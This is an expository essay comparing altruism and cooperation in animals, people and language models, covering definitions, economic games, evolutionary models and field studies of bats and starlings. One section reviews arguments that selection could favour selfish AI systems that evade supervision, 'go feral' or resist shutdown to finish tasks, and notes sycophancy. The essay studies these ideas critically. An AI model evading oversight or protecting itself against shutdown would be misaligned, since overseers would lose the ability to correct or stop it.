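# Altruism and Cooperation in Humans, Other Animals and AI Systems

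## What altruism and cooperation mean for animals, people and machines

Altruism, in everyday speech, means helping others for their sake. Cooperation means acting so that others gain, often along with oneself. Biologists, psychologists, economists and philosophers have long studied both, and computer scientists have recently begun running experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These fields define the words differently. Research on helping covers worker bees that never reproduce, people who donate blood, chimpanzees that hand a stick to a neighbour and language models that offer a stranger half of an imaginary hundred dollars, and no single definition fits all four comfortably.

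### Four definitions

Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's expected reproduction and raises another's, whatever the motive. In *Social semantics*, a review of how biologists use such terms, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) measure both effects over a whole lifetime. An animal that feeds a neighbour today and is fed by that neighbour next week may not have reduced its lifetime reproduction, in which case they call the behaviour mutually beneficial rather than altruistic.

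Psychological altruism is helping someone because you want their good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains this through ultimate desires, which a person does not hold merely as a step towards something else. Someone who visits a sick aunt in order to stay in her will wants the aunt's comfort only as a means. If the visitor would still want the aunt to be comfortable without an inheritance, thanks or a pleasant feeling afterwards, the desire is ultimate. An act can be altruistic in either the psychological or the biological sense without being altruistic in the other. For example, a parent may care for a child for the child's own sake, which is psychological altruism, but the care is not biologically altruistic because it raises the parent's own reproductive success.

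Prosocial behaviour is voluntary action meant to benefit another, whether or not the helper loses anything by it. The definition does not specify a motive, so a person who helps in the hope of a returned favour still behaves prosocially.

Cooperation is acting in a way that benefits others or the group, and often oneself as well. Some definitions are narrower. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science requires a cost to the actor, but acknowledges that real costs and benefits are hard to measure, so an apparent sacrifice may bring the actor an immediate return. West and colleagues don't require a cost, but they exclude by-products. For example, elephant dung feeds beetles, but this isn't cooperation under their definition because elephants did not evolve to produce dung for the beetles' benefit.

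### Benefit, intention and voluntariness

Prosocial behaviour is the easiest of the four to compare across species, because identifying it doesn't require counting offspring or deciding what the actor ultimately wants. Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, set three criteria for it. The act must benefit someone other than the actor. The actor must intend that benefit, which excludes accidental ones. The act must also be voluntary, meaning that nobody noticeably forced the actor, who could have done otherwise.

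Intention is the hardest criterion to test in animals because they cannot report it. Kopp and colleagues look for help that is selective, adjusted to the other's need, and persistent. Orangutan mothers, for example, use their bodies as a bridge between trees when an infant cannot cross alone, hold the position until the infant is across, and help less as it grows more able. If a monkey drops fruit and another picks it up, that is not evidence of intention unless the dropping depends on who sits below.

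Under these criteria, a failed attempt to help does not count. Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025), in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes*, disagree and argue that the intention to help is enough. One of their reasons is that "benefit" has no clear definition. A parent who buckles a protesting child into a car seat helps the child in the parent's view but not in the child's. In many helping experiments, the researcher drops an object on purpose, so whoever returns it solves no real problem. And if a chimpanzee gives a partner a tool that the partner then loses on the way to the food, the gift would not count as prosocial under the outcome criterion, because of an accident that happened after it was given.

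Li and colleagues also deny that the outcome criterion is more cautious. Kopp and colleagues already have to judge intention to separate a successful helper from an accidental one. The same judgement would separate a failed helper from an animal that was not trying to help. Li and colleagues add that leaving out failures discards data on clumsy toddlers and on how partners respond to a well-meant failure.

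The reply gives the better definition, and the one above ("meant to benefit") follows it. But this definition doesn't make intentions easier to observe. A successful, well-aimed act gives a researcher some evidence of what the actor was trying to do, but a failed one gives less.

### Four cases

The table runs the four cases through the four definitions.

| | Biological altruism | Psychological altruism | Prosocial behaviour | Cooperation |
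|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker bee | Yes | No sign of it | No | Yes |
| Blood donor | Probably not | Depends on the motive | Yes | Yes |
| Chimpanzee handing over a tool | Unknown | Unknown | Only if it is responding to the partner's need | Yes, if the partner gains |
| Language model giving away half of an imaginary sum | Does not apply | Unknown | Not without a real benefit; on the reply's definition, only if the model has an intention | No, since nobody gains |

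Sterile worker bees are the extreme biological case of altruism. They leave no offspring and spend their lives caring for the queen's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes this behaviour as "maximally altruistic". According to the same entry, insects presumably have no conscious intentions, and Kopp and colleagues want their definition to distinguish such inflexible, strongly inherited behaviour from prosocial action.

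The verdicts are nearly reversed for the blood donor. Giving blood is voluntary and meant to help, but a healthy adult replaces the lost blood, and there is no obvious reason to expect donors to have fewer children. Whether the donor is a psychological altruist depends on her motive. She might donate out of concern for patients, to look good at the office, or because she has a free afternoon.

A chimpanzee makes the same hand movement whether or not it intends to help a partner, so researchers need control conditions to tell the difference. Kopp and colleagues discuss one experiment in which chimpanzees passed sticks to a partner but did not do so selectively when the partner needed one, and they doubt that this was helping. In another, chimpanzees frequently picked the right tool from a set when they could see the partner's task, but chose at random when they could not, which looks much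 more like intentional helping.

### The language model's gift

A language model is an AI system that developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment, a program picks one, and the process repeats. The further training often includes reinforcement learning, in which a procedure scores the system's attempts and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, for instance by running programs or sending messages. A copy is another running instance of the same trained model. Since the trained model is a stored file, an operator can run thousands of copies at once.

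In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model, an imaginary budget such as $100 and asked how much it would transfer to an anonymous recipient. They calculated its answer from the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, and the average transfer was 46.4% of the budget. Like many economists, they use "altruism" to mean the amount given, whatever the reason for giving it.

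The model's gift is voluntary, at least in a thin sense, because the same prompt could also have produced a larger or smaller one. It benefits no one, because the recipient does not exist. The average gift alone is not enough to establish whether the model intended to help. When Zhang and colleagues told the model that it was a "generous" decision maker, the average rose to 49.1%; when they used "selfish" instead, it fell to 22.1%. A person instructed to play a selfish character would presumably give less too, so the drop does not prove that the neutral answer lacks intention. But it does make one prompt poor evidence of a cooperative disposition, meaning a tendency to cooperate that holds across situations, partners and wordings.

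Even if a model did have desires, their origin might matter to some philosophers. In a 2019 proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini and Schulz distinguish desires for another's good by the process that produced them. If an organism acquired such a desire because it was rewarded for having it, they still call this altruism, but a "non-classical" kind with a taint of egoism. Their proposal is about organisms, but a desire that a machine acquired through reinforcement learning would seem to belong in the same class, if training reward benefits the machine at all.

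### What a machine could give up

That is a large proviso. A bee forgoes offspring, a donor gives up blood and an hour, and a chimpanzee hands over a stick it might have used. For a machine, at least three things might count as a sacrifice, and each differs from food or money in an important way.

Most experiments with language models use dollars, points or tokens that exist only in the prompt. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) raises the stakes of a game by multiplying every payoff by a constant. A person who collects the winnings would get more money, but no one has shown that the change means anything to the model beyond a larger number in the prompt. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test that bears on this indirectly. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered a GPT model's score on an index of consistent choice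 by only 0.004 in decisions about risk. Another model, Qwen, became markedly less consistent as the stakes grew, the reverse of what one would expect if larger sums led it to take more care. The index measures consistency, not generosity, so neither result shows what the model would do for someone else.

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) treats a model's readiness to forgo personal reward in a simulated society as "compelling evidence of altruism". The paper documents that the model chooses, and justifies, actions that lower its character's score, but this leaves open whether a lower score is any worse for the model. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) gave 24 models forced choices framed as advice to a friend, so any imagined cost fell on the imagined friend. Andric acknowledges that a model in this position recommends altruism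 for others rather than choosing for itself.

During reinforcement learning, behaviour that lowers an agent's task score becomes rarer, much as behaviour that lowers reproduction becomes rarer under natural selection. An agent that gives up points so that another agent can have them therefore makes a sacrifice in this sense. But it does not consume, save or run short of points, and after training a poor score need not change the agent at all.

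For an AI agent, continued operation looks like the closest equivalent to survival. Shutting an agent down ends its work, but the operator can start the same model again from the stored file, and copies may be running elsewhere in the meantime. An agent that accepts shutdown so that a copy can finish the job makes a sacrifice only if stopping would frustrate some goal or preference it has. Its acceptance is not evidence for or against its having such a goal or preference.

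Experimenters who use food or money as payoffs know in advance that the payoff matters to the subject. A hungry animal wants food regardless of what the experimenter writes down, and money buys things that people already want. With a model, experimenters would have to establish separately that the payoff matters. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) raises the more general question of what a language model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of.

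### The games

An economic game is a simplified interaction with fixed rules and payoffs. Five of them recur in the research on people, animals and machines.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. A player who cares only about their own money gives nothing. Giving therefore suggests an other-regarding preference, which means valuing another's outcome for its own sake. However, a player might also give in order to look decent in front of the experimenter.

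In the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze first studied experimentally in 1982, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who expects this offers as little as possible. A generous offer is harder to interpret than in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject it, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection will also make one.

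In the trust game, an investor sends some of her money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, usually by three, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. If she sends all of her 10 units, he receives 30, and if he returns half, they each end up with 15. If she expects him to keep everything, she sends nothing, so she ends up with 10 and he ends up with 0.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

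| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect for this reason, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. A social dilemma is a situation with this structure, in which each does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

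The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four players have 20 tokens each and decide privately how many to contribute to a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four, contributor or not, so a player's earnings are

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions.

Each token put in the pot earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the person who contributed it. If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, the pot holds 80 and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps her tokens while the other three contribute theirs, the pot holds 60 and each player receives 24 from it, so the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20.

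When the same players meet repeatedly, a selfish player may have reason to contribute, because others may stop contributing if she stops. This is instrumental cooperation, which means cooperating because one expects it to benefit oneself or advance one's goals. A conditional cooperator, who cooperates if others do, can behave the same way whether she is calculating the benefits or simply thinks it fair to do her part.

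Many real situations are not social dilemmas. In *Helping in humans and other animals*, Bshary and Raihani (2017) compare the prisoner's dilemma with the "prisoner's delight", in which helping benefits the helper whatever the partner does, and the snowdrift game, in which helping benefits the helper only if the partner does not help. They suspect that many human public goods resemble the snowdrift game more than the usual laboratory public goods game. An animal or person who helps in such situations may be giving up nothing.

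### Are humans different?

The strong form of the claim that humans stand apart is that only humans are altruistic. Worker bees are altruistic in the biological sense, so the claim can only hold for psychological altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a weaker claim, that if "real" altruism requires a conscious intention to help, the vast majority of living creatures are capable of neither real altruism nor real selfishness. This allows for exceptions other than humans. Good evidence that even one other species, or a machine, sometimes helps another for the other's sake would refute the strong claim.

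The weak form of the claim is that humans differ from other animals in how much they help, whom they help or why. The amount of help alone doesn't set humans apart, since Bshary and Raihani judge that bees, ants and other highly social insects are arguably more helpful within their colonies than people are. Differences in whom they help look more promising. Insect workers help relatives, whereas humans, according to Bshary and Raihani, cooperate with unrelated individuals on a scale that no other species matches, from colleagues to disaster victims in distant countries. Some of this cooperation is parochial, meaning that it takes place within a group at the expense of outsiders. It is still just as unusual, though less impressive as kindness. The claim about motive is that people help out of concern for others or a sense of fairness, while other animals help for some different reason. This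 could be true even if chimpanzees helped as often as people do, so counting helpful acts would not be enough to test it.

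## Why helping evolves, and whether the reasons apply to machines

Suppose an animal that helps another gives up c expected offspring, and the animal it helps gains a larger number, b. If partners meet at random, helpers and non-helpers receive equal amounts of help, but only helpers lose offspring by giving it. Non-helpers therefore leave more offspring, and helping eventually disappears. The population ends up worse off, because each member would gain b − c if everyone helped. Helping can evolve only if its benefits go disproportionately to other helpers or return to the helper itself.

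### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that kinship can cause helping to evolve. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives often benefits copies of itself. Relatedness, r, is the probability that two individuals share a gene through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Say that a fraction x of the population has a gene for helping. With probability r, an animal's partner has the same version of the gene by descent. Otherwise the partner is in effect a random member of the population, who helps with probability x. The expected payoffs are

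helper: b × [r + (1 − r)x] − c

non-helper: b × (1 − r)x

Subtracting the second from the first leaves rb − c, so the gene for helping spreads if rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. In this simple model, the rule holds whether helpers are rare or common, because x cancels.

For full siblings (r = 1/2) with b = 3 and c = 1, rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, so helping spreads. For half-siblings (r = 1/4), rb is only 0.75, so selection doesn't favour the same act. The biologist J.B.S. Haldane supposedly joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. If he drowned, either rescue would save, on average, as many copies of the gene as his death lost.

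The rule describes how genes spread and does not specify the motive for helping. A bird might act in line with it by feeding any chick in its nest, and people may do so because they love their relatives.

### Reciprocity and reputation

In 1971 Robert Trivers proposed that helping an unrelated animal can benefit the helper if the recipient later returns the help, which biologists call direct reciprocity. Vampire bats that regurgitate blood for hungry group members are a much-discussed example. The political scientist Robert Axelrod later ran two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The simplest strategy, tit-for-tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Axelrod and Hamilton applied these results to biology in 1981.

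Let w be the probability that two players meet for another round. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, and two tit-for-tat players each earn b − c in every one. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets b in the first round and nothing after that. Tit-for-tat players can keep such defectors out if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

If b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another meeting must exceed 1/3. This condition applies once tit-for-tat is common. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses c in the first round with each of them and gets nothing back.

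Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes, since one accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations. A more generous version cooperates after a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 in this example. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if that went well and otherwise switches.

Many people help strangers who will never be able to return the favour. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity*, summarise this other route, indirect reciprocity, as "I help you and somebody else helps me". Suppose help gives the recipient a benefit b and reduces the helper's payoff by c, and helpers refuse anyone they know to be a defector. If helpers know a given individual's reputation with probability q, a defector among them still gets help from those who don't know, worth b(1 − q) on average, while a helper earns b − c. Helpers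 do better if q > c/b. They have to observe or hear about other people's behaviour, remember it and judge it, which Nowak and Sigmund link to the evolution of moral judgement. Gossip makes this much easier, which may be why only humans seem to practise indirect reciprocity in its full complexity.

### Group selection and an objection

Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for each other would defeat other tribes. In a simple model of this idea, a population is divided into m groups of at most n members. Cooperators give up fitness c to provide a benefit b to another member of their group, and offspring stay where they were born. When a group reaches its maximum size it may split, and another group then dies out. Within any mixed group defectors reproduce faster, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. If selection is weak and splitting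 is rare, cooperation can evolve when b/c > 1 + n/m. With b = 3 and c = 1, it can evolve in groups of up to ten members if there are more than five groups.

| Mechanism | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | Relatedness above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | Chance of another meeting above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | Chance of knowing a reputation above 1/3 |
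| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | Number of groups above half the maximum group size |

The conditions look alike, and many biologists, including West and colleagues, object that group selection is not a separate process from kin selection. Inclusive fitness theory, which grew out of Hamilton's work, adds an act's effect on the actor's own reproduction to its effect on the reproduction of others, weighted by their relatedness to the actor. Descent mattered in the derivation of Hamilton's rule only because it made helpers more likely to meet other helpers. Group living can have the same effect, so r, the rule's relatedness term, can stand for any statistical association between helpers. The theory also covers reciprocity, because the help an actor gets in return counts towards its own reproduction.

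The objection is right that one equation can cover every case, but the mechanisms require different abilities. An animal that returns favors has to remember who helped it, while a bird can feed the chicks in its nest without remembering this. For machines, which may have perfect copies but no lasting memory, these differences matter more than the shared equation.

### Why people cooperate so widely

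Other animals also have relatives, repeated encounters and groups, so these alone don't explain why human cooperation extends so much further. Researchers have proposed at least four rival explanations.

In their interdependence hypothesis, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues argue that early humans came to depend on each other for food. A hunter who needed partners to bring down large game had reason to care whether they stayed healthy and willing to help. On this account, joint hunting favoured shared intentionality, the ability and desire to share goals, attention and other mental states. Two people with a joint goal both want to act together, and both know that they both want this. If the account is right, people should help partners with their part of a task, object when a partner drops out and divide the spoils fairly, while other great apes should do little of this. Researchers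 dispute the claim about other apes, and some think that chimpanzees and orangutans also make joint commitments.

Babies share attention and point things out to adults at around the age of one, many years before they can hunt, so hunting does not easily explain why these skills appear so early. The cooperative breeding hypothesis offers an explanation based on species in which individuals other than the parents help raise the young. Once human mothers relied on such help, children who were better at engaging adults would have received more care. The hypothesis therefore predicts that these skills appear in infancy and are aimed mainly at adults. It also predicts that marmosets and tamarins, monkeys that breed cooperatively, are unusually helpful for primates, even though chimpanzees are much more closely related to us.

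Tomasello and González-Cabrera combine the two hypotheses by proposing that infants first evolved the basic skills to attract care, and that adults later used more developed versions for foraging. Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, objects that this overestimates other apes' abilities. Sharing attention with someone requires thinking about what they think about your own thinking, and there is little or no evidence that other apes can do this. Planer adds that the infants' strategy would have worked only if adults already found such exchanges rewarding. Planer instead proposes that shared intentionality evolved first among adult foragers, and that cooperative breeding then pushed its development into infancy.

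According to the theory of cultural group selection, groups whose norms encourage cooperation expand at the expense of others, and their norms spread with them. If so, societies should differ in how much they cooperate even when their members are genetically similar, and people should cooperate less with those who don't share their norms. Critics doubt that groups differ enough for competition between them to matter much. They also point out that a cooperative norm can spread simply because it benefits the individuals who follow it.

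The last explanation is that helping strangers is a mistake. If our ancestors lived in small groups, they were likely to meet the same people again, and treating a lasting relationship as a single encounter could do them more harm than wasting one favour. People today would then respond to signs of a future meeting or an audience, even when they know that an encounter is anonymous and will not be repeated. The more often our hunter-gatherer ancestors dealt with strangers, the less plausible this explanation is.

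An anonymous gift to a stranger does little to distinguish these accounts, because it could come from a norm the giver has absorbed or from a misfiring instinct. Large differences between societies in such giving would favour cultural group selection over a universal instinct. None of the accounts implies that the giver is insincere, since a misfiring instinct can still consist of real concern for the stranger.

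### Which mechanisms reach machines

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent as the most obvious selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score in training. Developers and users also replace models that perform badly. Both processes can favour cooperation, but only if cooperating improves a model's training score or helps it do what users want.

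Kin selection would apply to copies of a model if a developer kept or discarded models according to how well all their copies performed together. Hamilton's rule reduces to b > c if r is taken to be 1, since the copies are identical. But b and c are numbers of offspring, and an agent that gives computing time to a copy doesn't by doing so cause anyone to make more copies. Without selection by the developer, the rule therefore doesn't apply. Similarly, a developer who tests whole teams of agents and keeps the best team is practising a form of group selection.

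Reciprocity requires memory. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh can return a favour within a conversation but not in a later one, unless the operator gives it a record of earlier conversations. Reputation also requires a stable identity, but an operator can easily restart a badly behaved agent under a new name, which lowers q.

Language models also have a route to cooperative behaviour that no animal has. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of promises, thanks and arguments about fairness. They could pick up human habits of cooperation without going through any of the processes that produced those habits.

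### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution will push AI systems away from caring about people. Natural selection needs variation, resemblance between successive generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI development meets all three conditions, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy the successful ones more widely. Hendrycks expects competing companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI and supervise it less. An agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to win. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an AI system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system has any intentions.

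Hendrycks then argues that the usual mechanisms would not protect humans. AI systems will have reason to reciprocate only as long as people have something to offer them, much as humans rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection would make AI systems favour each other over humans, who are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems. Groups of AI systems alone would outcompete mixed groups unless the humans contributed something. Hendrycks states the condition for kin selection backwards, requiring the ratio of cost (c) to benefit (b) to exceed relatedness (r). The conclusion still holds under the correct condition, rb > c, because if r is close to zero, rb will not exceed c.

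The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the three conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many docile and obedient dogs. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to build, keep and release, and they have reasons to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and may build AI systems for war. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

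In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels doubt that the comparison with domestic animals is reassuring. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They argue that farmers select for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether they can control the animal, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might affect whether they can control the AI. When anyone can copy and modify a model, there is no single breeder, and some users will select for virality or the ability to evade filters.

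Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many people without central control is still human selection, as it was when medieval farmers bred crops. He also discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. People chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring, so the process differs from evolution in the wild, though it may look similar. On intelligence, he points out that chess computers have become vastly stronger without becoming harder to control.

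The chess example is weak evidence because a chess program can only choose chess moves. However well it plays, it has no opportunity to evade control, unlike an agent that can run code and send messages. Boudry and Friederich also set aside the argument, which doesn't depend on evolution, that an AI system might protect itself simply because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off.

Still, their reply shows that selection by itself need not make AI systems selfish. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that humans will, at least at first, decide which systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. How long they will keep that control is uncertain. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the type that selection eventually favours can take many generations to dominate if it starts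 out rare or has only a small advantage. Good behaviour in today's systems would therefore be weak evidence about what selection would sustain if people lost control of the process.

Selection by humans does not necessarily produce care either. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes current AI as selected for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic, the opposite of selfish. But the paper also warns that a system that pleases its users may confirm their delusions. Developers who reward a system for pleasing answers teach it to please, but a system that cared about its users would sometimes have to disappoint them.

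### Copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Copies might also cooperate because of how they reason, whatever their evolutionary history. Suppose that an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs given earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Its partner is a copy with the same instructions, and they can't communicate. The agent might take its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. Let p be the probability that the copy makes the same choice, whichever one the agent makes. The expected payoffs are

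cooperate: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

defect: 1p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better if 3p > 5 − 4p, or p > 5/7 (about 71%). At p = 0.9, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting 1.4. An agent reasons this way under evidential decision theory, in which the best act is the one it would be the best news to learn you had done.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act would cause, and its choice does not cause the copy's choice. If the copy cooperates with some fixed probability s, the agent's expected payoff is 3s from cooperating and 5s + (1 − s), or 1 + 4s, from defecting. Defecting is always better, by 1 + s, so the agent should defect even if it is certain that its copy will do the same. A defender can say that the two choices match because both come from the same model, and that cooperating doesn't change the model. The evidentialist can answer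 that copies who reason as she does get 3 each, while causal reasoners get 1.

The 5/7 threshold is easy to misapply to language models. A program usually picks a model's words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same prompt differently. Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time and knows this about itself. Two independent copies then make the same choice in 82% of games (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), well above 5/7. But the partner cooperates 90% of the time whatever the agent does, so the agent's choice is no new evidence about the partner's, and even an evidential reasoner should defect. The argument for cooperating works only if the agent is unsure how its model tends to choose, or if something links the two random draws.

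Program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, gives even a causal reasoner grounds to cooperate, because each player's choice of program affects what the other side does. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program makes the partner's program defect and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

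This solution is fragile, because one extra space would make two programs count as different. Later versions avoid this by having a program cooperate when it can prove that the other will cooperate. For AI agents, the program would have to include the prompt as well as the model, since the same model can behave very differently with different instructions. Each side would also need assurance that the program it inspects is the one running. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so inspection makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

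In all of these arguments, each copy cares only about its own payoff, so any cooperation is instrumental. If both copies instead care about the total, perhaps because they work for the same operator, the dilemma disappears, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. A copy that cooperates in an experiment might therefore be reasoning about its similarity to its partner or might care about the joint result, and neither motive would show how it treats people.

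### Natural and artificial agents

Before asking why machines would cooperate, one might ask whether they are agents in the way animals are. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that developers who want more human-like AI study how biological agents evolved. He argues that the lineage leading to humans passed through increasingly complex and qualitatively different forms of agency. His book *The Evolution of Agency* describes four: early vertebrates could pursue goals, early mammals were intentional agents, early apes were rational agents, and early humans could also act as joint agents with others. An artificial system that skipped these stages might produce fluent language without the organisation that underlies it in humans.

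In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) describes natural agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to do so in the current situation and monitor whether their actions are working. A coding agent that has to repair a faulty program fits this description, though a language model that answers a single question hardly does. The coding agent reads the code, makes a change and runs the tests, and if some still fail, it tries something else. Feedback control therefore can't be what separates animals from such an agent. Even a thermostat has a simple version, since it compares the room's temperature with a target and turns the heating on or off.

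Other differences remain after this test. The coding agent gets its goal from a user and may have nothing to pursue once its code passes the tests, whereas an animal gets hungry again without instructions. The agent also depends on software around the model to run its commands and return the results. It isn't obvious how much these differences matter. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) distinguishes several kinds and levels of agency, and a system could have some but not all of them.

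Shared agency is the form of agency most relevant to cooperation. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) discuss agents that play roles and interact with each other in *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey*, which looks like teamwork. But if a program assigns the roles and passes the messages, the agents may each be doing a separate job. According to Tomasello, partners with a joint goal keep each other informed, help when the other gets stuck and recognise an obligation not to abandon the task. To show that AI agents share goals in this sense, researchers would need to see them do these things without being told to, and even then the agents might only be imitating human teams.

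According to the interdependence hypothesis, early humans acquired cooperative habits because they needed partners to get food. Developers can create a rough equivalent by scoring two AI agents only on what they achieve together. Each agent would then have to take account of its partner to score well, but an agent that treated its partner as a useful tool could score just as well as one that cared about it.

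## Observation outside the laboratory: animals, people and deployed AI agents

Mathematical models show when helping would benefit the helper. Researchers have to watch bat roosts, hotel reception desks or the logs of AI systems to find out who actually helps whom. They can count donated meals, returned wallets and shared files, but it is much harder to tell what the helper gave up, what return it could expect and what it wanted.

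### Vampire bats

Common vampire bats live on blood alone. When one fails to find a meal at night, another bat in the roost often feeds it regurgitated blood. According to *Reciprocity*, the bats live in groups of eight to twelve within colonies that can exceed 2,000, and females often move between roosts. *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships* (Ripperger and Carter, 2021) describes females that feed both relatives and non-relatives with whom they have a social bond.

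If kinship alone explained food sharing, bats would feed only their relatives. If returned favours mattered, the food a bat gives a partner should depend on what it gets from that partner. Early field studies found that help given and help received correlate, and later work confirmed this. In experiments on captive colonies, researchers have also removed one bat, kept it without food for a day, put it back and recorded which bats fed it. This guarantees that the recipient is hungry, which an observer in the wild can only guess.

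Bats also feed non-relatives, so kinship can't be the whole explanation for food sharing. The correlation between giving and receiving is harder to interpret. Bats that spend a lot of time together have more chances to feed each other, so past sharing would predict future sharing even if no bat kept track of favours. Donors might also benefit in ways other than being fed. Ripperger and Carter used proximity sensors to see which bats met while foraging in the wild, and found that long-term cooperative relationships predicted these meetings. If bonded partners also help each other forage, counting only donated meals understates what a donor gets back.

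Biologists still disagree about how common reciprocity is among animals. *Game theory in biology* describes a growing tendency to look for other explanations, and cites a review that found firm evidence of reciprocity to be rare. For example, birds that mob a predator may each be acting in their own interest, even though neighbours appear to take turns at a dangerous job. The birds that start a mob are often parents with a nest nearby, and those that join later run less risk and also benefit if the predator leaves. Many of the joiners belong to other species, which makes an exchange of favours even less likely. However, field experiments with pied flycatchers do support reciprocity between neighbours.

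### Superb starlings

Some animals may return favours so slowly that a study of a few seasons would miss the exchange. In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) followed superb starlings in central Kenya for 20 years, or 40 breeding seasons. The birds live in groups of 7 to 60 with up to seven breeding pairs. On average, about five other group members help at each nest by feeding the chicks and defending the nest. Average relatedness within a group is 0.08, lower than between first cousins.

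Starlings favour relatives when helping at nests. A 0.19 increase in relatedness was associated with a 76% higher rate of helping. But a lot of help went to non-relatives, including 62% of the help from males that had stayed in the group they were born in. A shortage of relatives doesn't fully explain this, because on days when a bird could choose between the nests of relatives and non-relatives, it still had a 39% chance, on average, of helping at a non-relative's nest.

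In most cooperatively breeding birds, a helper may become a breeder but rarely goes back to helping. Superb starlings switch in both directions, and 73% of the 329 birds with complete life histories switched more than once. A breeder can therefore later help a bird that once helped it. Earl and colleagues identified 528 pairs in which they could have observed this reciprocal help, and they observed it in 142 (27%). On average, 272 days passed between giving and receiving help. After controlling for kinship, they found that reciprocating pairs helped at 2.7 times the rate of other pairs.

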